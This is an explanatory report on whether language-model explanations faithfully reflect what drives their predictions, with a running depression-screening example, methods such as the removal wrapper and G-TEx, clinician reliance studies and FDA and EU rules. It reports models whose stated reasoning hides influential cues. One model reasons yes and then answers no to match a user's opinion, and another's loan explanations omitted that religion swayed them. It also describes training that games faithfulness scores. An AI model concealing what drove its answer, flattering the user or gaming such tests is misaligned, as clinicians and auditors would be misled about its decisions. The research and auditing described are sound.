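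Models trained only to name a word in a tweet also improved at two other styles of explanation, blanking words out and rewriting the tweet to reverse the answer. This is encouraging because a word that supports an answer looks very different from a text that contradicts it. The gain carried over less well to new tasks. After training on tweets, naming improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news titles, but models did poorly at the other two styles on tasks they had not been trained on.

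Training could also make the model less accurate. After the larger model was trained to name words, its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on news titles and from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence pairs. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop, which seems too generous. If the model's predictions became less confident, they may also change more easily, which would raise its pass rate without improving its explanations. The result for tweets is more convincing because accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8%.

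The study also doesn't show that the models learned anything about themselves, since "hate", like the phrases ARBITER cited, would influence almost any classifier. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained a copy of it to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The untrained model was exactly right 8.9% of the time and the trained copy 83.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, with the same training about Qwen's answers, reached 58.1%. So another model can learn much of the skill, but a model does seem to have an advantage in learning about itself.

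However, the trained copy was explaining the original Qwen, and training a model on explanations can change its own answers. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model describes its old or new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour, with a penalty for changing its earlier answers. Some answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. A clinic can't tell from the text of an explanation whether it fits the current model or an earlier one, so a supplier who trains a model on explanations should test the explanations it gives against the version being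 sold.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make certain choices, and some of them began to report their new preferences accurately without being trained to report them. Those models also used more similar parts of the network for deciding and reporting. However, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that training a model to report low-level internal signals carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

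Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained how models reason before answering. They gave a model a question with a planted cue, such as the user's opinion, and had a second model read the reasoning and predict what the first would answer without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training favoured the rewritten version. In one case, gpt-oss-120b had to judge whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut. After training, it reasoned that the answer was yes, then wrote that it would say no to match the user's opinion.

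On pairs of sentences, the second model detected 87% of influential cues, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructions alone helped far less, even when the prompt described the test. But on ordinary related questions without planted cues, reading the reasoning improved prediction accuracy by only 2.4 points on sentence pairs and 3 points on one set of ethical questions, up from 1.5 points on each. On two other datasets, predictions improved because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because its reasoning revealed more.

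The method also did little for cues that argue against an answer. Hase and Potts score detection by

G-mean = √[share of real influences detected × share of harmless cues correctly ignored]

For Qwen3-235B, this rose from 34% to 72% for cues favouring an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. "Eating normally" is evidence against depression, so a screening model trained this way might still leave it out. The referral also resembles the ordinary questions more than the planted cues, and Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two.

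### Guiding the rationale with highlights

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, use attribution highlights to steer the written explanation. Their system, G-TEx, is also a chapter of Sun's thesis. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict only the label.
2. Use its attention weights to find the most important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases.
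3. Build a graph that links those words to one another.
4. Add a layer that passes information along the links, and train the model to write both a label and an explanation.

The G-TEx experiments used two older models, T5-large and BART-large, and three datasets: e-SNLI (comparing two sentences), ComVE (spotting which of two statements defies common sense) and ECQA (commonsense questions). They measured faithfulness with the inserted-word test from Atanasova and colleagues. The table compares ordinary training with G-TEx, using the type of highlight that did best overall in each case.

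| Dataset and model | Inserted word omitted, when it changed the answer | Such omissions as a share of all examples |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, T5 | 47.7% → 33.3% | 17.7% → 10.1% |
| e-SNLI, BART | 57.7% → 45.2% | 22.5% → 14.6% |
| ComVE, T5 | 92.4% → 90.5% | 69.0% → 57.5% |
| ComVE, BART | 91.1% → 87.9% | 70.5% → 58.3% |

The largest improvements in the last column, those on ComVE, overstate how much the explanations improved, because that column also falls when insertions change fewer answers. Dividing it by the middle column gives the share of examples whose answer changed, which fell from about 75% to 63% for T5 on ComVE. Most of T5's improvement there therefore came from steadier answers, and its explanations still omitted the influential word nine times out of ten. On e-SNLI, most of the improvement came from changes in the explanations.

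The graph accounted for only part of G-TEx's improvement. Yuan and colleagues also retrained T5 with the important words listed at the end of the input instead. With highlighted phrases, this reduced omissions on e-SNLI to 13.2%, more than half of the way to G-TEx's 10.1%. But highlights that linked pairs of words raised T5's omissions on ComVE from 69.0% to 76.9%.

G-TEx depends on its highlights being right. They are based on attention weights, which are disputed evidence of what drove a prediction. They also come from the model trained in the first step, but a different model makes the final prediction. If the highlights missed the counselling referral, the graph would steer the rationale towards sleep and choir, making it more likely to omit the referral. G-TEx also needs a separate part of the network that reads the whole input before writing begins, which most current chat models lack.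 Luo and colleagues mention a newer method by Alon and colleagues that estimates which parts of the input drove the answer and makes the model attend to them while it explains, but it also requires access to the model's internals.

### Removing what the explanation left out

Luo and colleagues' own method, the removal wrapper, works through a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. On the clinic's note, it would run as follows:

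1. A second language model lists the concepts in the note: the referral, age, sleep, choir, eating and the denial of self-harm.
2. The screening model scores the note and explains its score.
3. The second model checks which concepts the explanation credits. Here they are sleep and choir.
4. The second model deletes everything else, which leaves "Wakes at four most mornings and cannot get back to sleep. Has stopped going to choir, which she used to love."
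5. The screening model scores and explains this shorter note in a new conversation. The clinic sees only the new score and explanation.

Luo and colleagues first tested the wrapper on questions with a planted hint, using Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. They measured the acknowledgement rate, Matton and colleagues' correlation between a concept's effect and how often explanations cite it, and the normalised gain from the prediction tests.

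| Measure | Qwen: before → after | Gemma: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hint acknowledged | 0.23 → 1.00 | 0.12 → 1.00 |
| Correlation of effects and citations | 0.27 → 0.87 | 0.34 → 0.92 |
| Normalised gain | −0.08 → 0.21 | −0.19 → 0.13 |

The wrapper guarantees a perfect acknowledgement rate without making the model any more likely to acknowledge hints. The rate counts only answers that the hint changed, and the wrapper deletes any hint that the explanation didn't acknowledge, so an unacknowledged hint can't change an answer.

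The second dataset, BBQ, contains questions that invite social stereotypes, such as which of two panellists, one of whom uses a wheelchair, knew her material. On 100 of these questions, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma and from 0.73 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.78 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B. The intervals overlap, and the normalised gains were small. The wrapper roughly halved the number of influential but uncredited concepts for Gemma (19 to 10) and the larger Qwen (12 to 6), but not for the smaller Qwen (15 to 16), which credited different concepts from one run to the next and so caused the wrapper to delete different ones each time.

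The wrapper does not address cited reasons that had no influence on the prediction, so Luo and colleagues combined it with a method that splits a question into smaller ones and answers each in a separate conversation. For the larger Qwen model, the combination cut the number of low-influence concepts credited in explanations from 25 to 12.

The wrapper would barely change the score of 0.82 for the clinic's student, because the shorter note is nearly the same as the highlights alone, which averaged 0.80 in the deletion test. Removing only the referral took her score below the threshold for a follow-up call, but the wrapper also deletes the evidence against depression, and the two removals cancel each other out. The new explanation may be faithful to the new score, but that score ignores the evidence against depression. Comparing the scores before and after wouldn't reveal this problem.

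The method could do more damage when the model gives a low score. Suppose a note says that a patient has been giving away her belongings, a possible warning sign of suicide, and the model gives it a low score, citing only her normal appetite. The wrapper would delete the warning sign before asking again. Luo and colleagues argue that uncredited influences are often details that should not count, such as gender in hiring, but most details in a clinical note should count. Their three measures all concern faithfulness, so they can't show how often deletion turns a right answer into a wrong one. A clinic using the method would need to keep the original score on the screen and show what the wrapper had deleted.

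The wrapper also has the same weakness as the two-network design, because the first explanation acts as the selector. If the referral made the model more likely to write about sleep than about eating, the referral would still have influenced the shorter note. Luo and colleagues recognise a similar problem in the splitting method, where the model reads the whole question before choosing the smaller ones. Their argument that a deleted concept cannot influence the final answer therefore holds for the last query but not for the whole system.

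### Training a model to pass the test

Training for a faithfulness score may improve the score without improving the explanations. If a supplier rewards a model whenever deleting its highlights lowers the depression score, the model could learn to highlight the referral, but it could also learn to give low scores to notes with broken sentences. Either would raise comprehensiveness. Deleting random phrases would reveal the second problem, because those deletions would lower the score too.

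Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, measured how much training a model to score higher on one faithfulness test improves its scores on others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them with one test. They then trained three small models to favour the highest-scoring chains and, in one version, to avoid the lowest-scoring ones. Four of the tests changed the written reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols, or paraphrasing it. If the reasoning is faithful, the answer should change after the first three but not after a paraphrase.

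Training for one of these four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, slightly more than the 36 expected if improvements and declines were equally likely. Training for the added-mistake test worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because a model that has learned to react to changes in its reasoning also reacts to harmless ones.

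Results were steadier with a test that alters the model, making it unlearn the knowledge behind a step of its reasoning, and then checks whether its answer changes. Training for this test improved scores on other tests in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. The average gains in the study were small, at 0.013 or 0.020 depending on the training method, for scores that mostly run from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues also note that all the tests are proxies, so improving on every one would not prove that the reasoning had become faithful.

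The clinic should test the explanations with a method the supplier did not use in training. If the supplier trained with deletions, the clinic can use natural replacements or ask staff to predict scores for pairs of notes. If the supplier trained with planted cues, the clinic should change ordinary details such as the referral.

### Costs and closed models

| Method | Main cost | Usable with a closed commercial model? |
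|---|---|---|
| Predict only from selected phrases | Training two or three networks, or one extra query per note | Only with separate conversations |
| Train on measured influence | About 29 to 43 GPU-hours per model for Doi and colleagues | Only if the supplier does the training |
| Guide the rationale with highlights (G-TEx) | Training a model twice and extracting highlights for every note | No |
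| Remove uncredited concepts and ask again | About five queries per note, two of them to the screening model | Yes |

Training costs more at the start but adds nothing to the cost of each note. Hase and Potts estimate that a small version of their experiment costs only about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours. A clinic could easily spend more on checking that the trained model still gives the right scores than on the training itself.

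A clinic using a closed model can also report measurements instead of the model's own explanation. Deleting each of the note's six sentences in turn, with twenty runs for each version and for the full note, takes 140 queries. The screen could then show "Without the referral sentence, the score falls from 0.82 to 0.45." Like the explanation from Shen's linear probe, which is the probe's own arithmetic, this line reports a calculation, so it doesn't rely on a written rationale that could omit the referral. The clinic would also need to delete some sentences together to detect overlapping evidence. That many queries may be too expensive for every note, but not for a sample or for scores close to the threshold.

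## Relying on explanations in health screening

An explanation can influence a clinician whether or not it is faithful. Before deciding how to use explanations, a screening service needs to know whether they help clinicians reject wrong scores or make clinicians more likely to accept them.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a small study of readers alongside their faithfulness tests. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a short reply to each of 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a forum for medical questions. Five doctors and ten lay people rated all 90 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

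| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

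The doctors thought ChatGPT-5's replies were clearly more accurate and complete than the other two models', but the lay people trusted all three about equally. The lay people did find Gemini's replies the easiest to understand, though the doctors considered them the least complete. Across the 30 posts, lay trust rose with the doctors' accuracy ratings for Gemini (a correlation of 0.47) but not for ChatGPT-5 (0.03).

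The paper's abstract describes the doctors as assessing faithfulness, but they rated the quality of the replies, and the prompt didn't ask the models to explain themselves. The study does suggest that a patient's trust is a poor guide to whether medical text is accurate.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. The first group had no help. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

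| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges depend on whether the text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

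Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors. It did so compared with the list of five, but not compared with the plain diagnosis, since radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in those two groups. The 7.2 points seem to have come from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and from radiologists following its right answers slightly more often. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. The radiologists also followed right diagnoses about as often when the reasoning behind them was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%), so they may not have relied on the reasoning much.

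Citations can have a stronger effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

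The overall gain hides a large difference between answers that seemed well supported and those that didn't:

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the physicians themselves decided which answers seemed supported, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Wrong answers that appear to have support may also be harder to reject for other reasons. Ignoring citations would still be a mistake for physicians, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when its answer had a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% when it had none. But when an answer is wrong, apparent support makes it very persuasive.

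Clinicians also follow wrong advice that comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms and saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably fix this. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Similarly, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased output greatly reduced what physicians gained from a model's help, and that adding a chain of thought did not restore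 it.

Other evidence suggests that explanations can help people judge a model's answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model. They recovered from its wrong answers 27.5% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 47.5% when they also saw its explanation. They agreed with its right answers 62.5% of the time without the explanation and 89.2% with it.

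The difference may depend on how easily a reader can check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. A reader can test an argument about an LSAT question using only the question, but an intake note may not contain enough information to check a score. A reviewer could then confirm that the highlighted words are in the note without learning whether the score is right.

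Another way to reduce over-reliance, also listed in *Trusting the Tool*, is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. This isn't enough by itself, because Chanda's physicians did it and still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a wrong one seemed well supported. It may also make the model's suggestions less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards.

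### Screening 1,000 people

Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people, 5% of whom have depression. The model gives a high score to 80% of the people with depression (its sensitivity) and a low score to 90% of those without it (its specificity).

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Low score | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 people with high scores, or 30%, are depressed. The other 95 are false positives, so much of the reviewer's job is to recognise them.

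Convincing highlights can make false positives harder to dismiss. Suppose the reviewer would correctly dismiss all 95 after reading the notes alone, but the highlights look convincing on 60 of them. If the reviewer behaved like Chanda's physicians, they would change their mind and refer roughly 39 of those 60 people and 3 of the other 35. That is about 42 unnecessary referrals, compared with about 8 if none of the highlights looked convincing. The rates come from dermatology questions and may not apply to depression screening, but they show how much convincing highlights could matter when most high scores are wrong.

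Convincing highlights would also stop the reviewer from dismissing some correct scores. If the reviewer would otherwise dismiss 10 of the 40 people who are depressed, convincing highlights would change the reviewer's mind about roughly eight of them, compared with three for unconvincing highlights. Hiding the highlights would therefore lead to fewer unnecessary referrals but more missed patients.

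Faithful highlights would solve only part of the problem. If a noisy flatmate is waking the student early, "Wakes at four most mornings" may mislead the reviewer even if it is quoted accurately and drove the score. Showing evidence on both sides, including "Eating normally", would help more, as would asking the student about her sleep. Faithfulness helps when a false positive comes from something irrelevant. If the screen had attributed the score to the counselling referral, the reviewer would have had good reason to doubt the score.

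The ten missed people are among 865 with low scores, and a clinic that reviews only high scores will never open their notes. Even if someone does open them, there may be no highlights to check, as with some systems in the suicide-risk competition. These misses are errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the software did not flag it.

Missed cases may be more common in practice than in this example. *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and found few that had tested a system in real clinical use. In one of the studies, language models recognised only 60% of dementia cases, and missed cases made up 70% of their errors.

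Checking a random sample of people with low scores is likely to find few of the missed cases. If the clinic interviewed 100 of the 865 people, it would expect to find about one of the ten who are depressed, with a 29% chance of finding none. It could find more by interviewing people who scored just under the threshold, if missed cases tend to be there. Rereading the notes can't replace interviews, because a note may contain no sign of depression.

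### How much faithfulness each use needs

Finding passages for a clinician to read requires little faithfulness, because a warning sign matters even if it did not affect the model's score. The quotations must be accurate and have enough context, and the system must find most of what a clinician would want to see, including in notes with low scores. Labeling the passages "Reasons for this score" instead of "Passages to read" requires different evidence, because it makes a claim about the model rather than the note.

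To justify a referral, the clinician needs reasons that are true of the patient. The clinician can write "She wakes at four and has stopped going to choir" after confirming both facts, even if neither affected the model. Adding "and the screening system scored her 0.81" appears to provide a third piece of evidence. But the score mostly counts the two symptoms again if it came from them, and is little evidence about her health if it came from the counselling referral. A clinician who wants to cite the score therefore needs to know what drove it, at least for notes of that kind.

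Auditing a model for bias or shortcuts requires the most faithful explanations, and completeness is especially important. An explanation that mentions the referral gives an auditor something to investigate, but one that omits it is almost no evidence that the referral had no effect. For example, religion influenced Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions without being mentioned in its explanations. An auditor should therefore test a feature directly by changing it and measuring how the score changes.

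### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge explanations by whether they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them, a property they call actionability. They propose treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, not as an account of how the model reached its answer. For instance, a medical system could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

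This suits the first of the three uses well. A list of signs for and against depression could help a clinician even if the model that wrote it never produced a score. It would also show "Eating normally" to a reviewer who might otherwise see only the highlighted symptoms.

People who rely on a model's explanation may act on reasons that had nothing to do with its prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they describe actionability as adding to faithfulness, not replacing it. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that an explanation's value lies in its arguments rather than in revealing how the model decided.

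The two positions are compatible if the requirement depends on what the person acts on. A clinician who checks each argument against the patient and then decides independently doesn't need to know how the model decided, but one who follows the score because the reasons sound sensible does. In practice both will use the same screen, and a busy clinician may switch between these approaches in a single afternoon.

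Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, propose a compromise for mental health screening. They would calculate attribution scores with methods such as SHAP and have a language model turn the scores into a clinical narrative, with support from clinical guidelines. They say that a SHAP chart is of little use to a psychiatrist in a 15-minute consultation, which seems right. They also treat the scores as technically faithful, but attribution methods can disagree with each other and fail deletion tests.

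The rewriting can also introduce errors. Suppose SHAP gives "Wakes at four" a high score and the narrative reads, "Early waking suggests a severe depressive episode." The score shows only that the phrase raised the prediction, so the language model added the clinical claim. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn about such narratives and recommend a verification step. Kandala and colleagues present no experiment. They note that researchers rarely evaluate an explanation's fidelity and clinical usefulness together.

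### Testing a system on local notes

A clinic can't take any of these properties from a supplier's results on film reviews or exam questions. It can test them on its own notes as follows:

1. Choose the notes and record the exact model version, prompt and threshold. The 1,000 people above would supply 40 correct high scores, 95 false positives and 10 missed cases, to which the clinic could add 145 correct low scores.
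2. Check every quotation against the note with a program. Afolabi and colleagues' prompt demanded an exact, continuous copy with the same capitals and punctuation. A person should then look for lost context, such as a missing "Denies".
3. Run unchanged notes several times, then repeat with harmless edits such as an extra space.
4. Delete the highlighted phrases together, and compare the result with deleting random phrases of the same length. If a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" replaces the highlights, it should replace the random phrases too, because the placeholder itself may affect the score.
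5. Change features that the explanations rarely mention, such as the referral route, the patient's ethnicity or the note writer's style, and see whether the scores move.
6. Test low scores separately by adding a symptom that the note lacks, with an irrelevant sentence as the control.
7. Report every result separately for false positives, missed cases and each main patient group.
8. Have reviewers judge some notes with highlights and others without, assigned at random, and count how many false positives they dismiss and how many depressed patients they keep.
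9. Repeat the tests on the same notes after any change to the model or prompt, and add some recent notes in case the patients have changed.

For the first step, the clinic has to interview some people with low scores as well as those with high scores, or it won't know who was missed. Ten missed cases are too few to give reliable percentages. At the rates in the example, collecting 50 would require screening about 5,000 people.

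Explanations are also hard to test for small groups of patients. If the clinic tests 20 notes from patients who speak English as a second language and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). With 100 notes and no failures, the limit falls to 3%. A clinic that can't collect enough notes from a group should say that it doesn't know how well the explanations work for that group.

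The number of queries is manageable. Each note needs 50: five runs of the original, five without the highlights, 20 with random deletions, and five for each of four changed features. That makes 14,500 queries for 290 notes, and steps 3 and 6 would add some more. The interviews and the reviewers' time will probably cost much more than the queries.

The clinic should decide in advance what it will do with a bad result. If many quotations are inaccurate, it should turn the highlights off. If the quotations are accurate and useful but deleting them changes the score no more than deleting random text does, it can keep them as passages to read and remove any claim that they explain the score. If the referral route changes the score substantially, a better explanation would only disclose the problem, so the clinic needs to use a different model or remove the referral route before scoring.

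### What the rules require

In the United States, software that helps clinicians make decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. In short, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Fourth, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

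The FDA recommends that suppliers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind that method and the results of validation studies. The description should include any patient groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing information.

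In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the clinician can't see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". In another, a program that ranks treatments for depression by their results in clinical studies fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify which studies best match the patient.

The phrase about key variables comes close to requiring faithful explanations. A rationale that cited sleep when the referral drove the score would give the clinician the wrong variables. But the guidance calls for a basis that a clinician can review, which a plausible rationale could easily seem to provide. It doesn't call for suppliers to delete the cited evidence, edit the input or otherwise measure whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour.

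Some screening tools would probably count as devices however good their explanations were. The FDA's examples of devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences, which suggests that it would treat dementia screening from recordings the same way. Software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations, and that could apply to an urgent suicide-risk alert. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients fails a different criterion. Software that fails a criterion remains a regulated device, but failing doesn't prohibit its use.

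The rules for generative AI medical devices may change. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposal would rate a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be.

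The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a different approach but leaves a similar gap. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the danger of relying on the output automatically. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't cover every medical device. The European Commission has since proposed changes to the Act, so a European clinic should check which duties currently apply.

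Neither the FDA guidance nor these articles set a test of faithfulness. A supplier could document its system thoroughly and give clinicians a readable reason for every score without checking whether those reasons affected the scores. A clinic that wants evidence that they did will have to ask for it in the contract or collect it itself.
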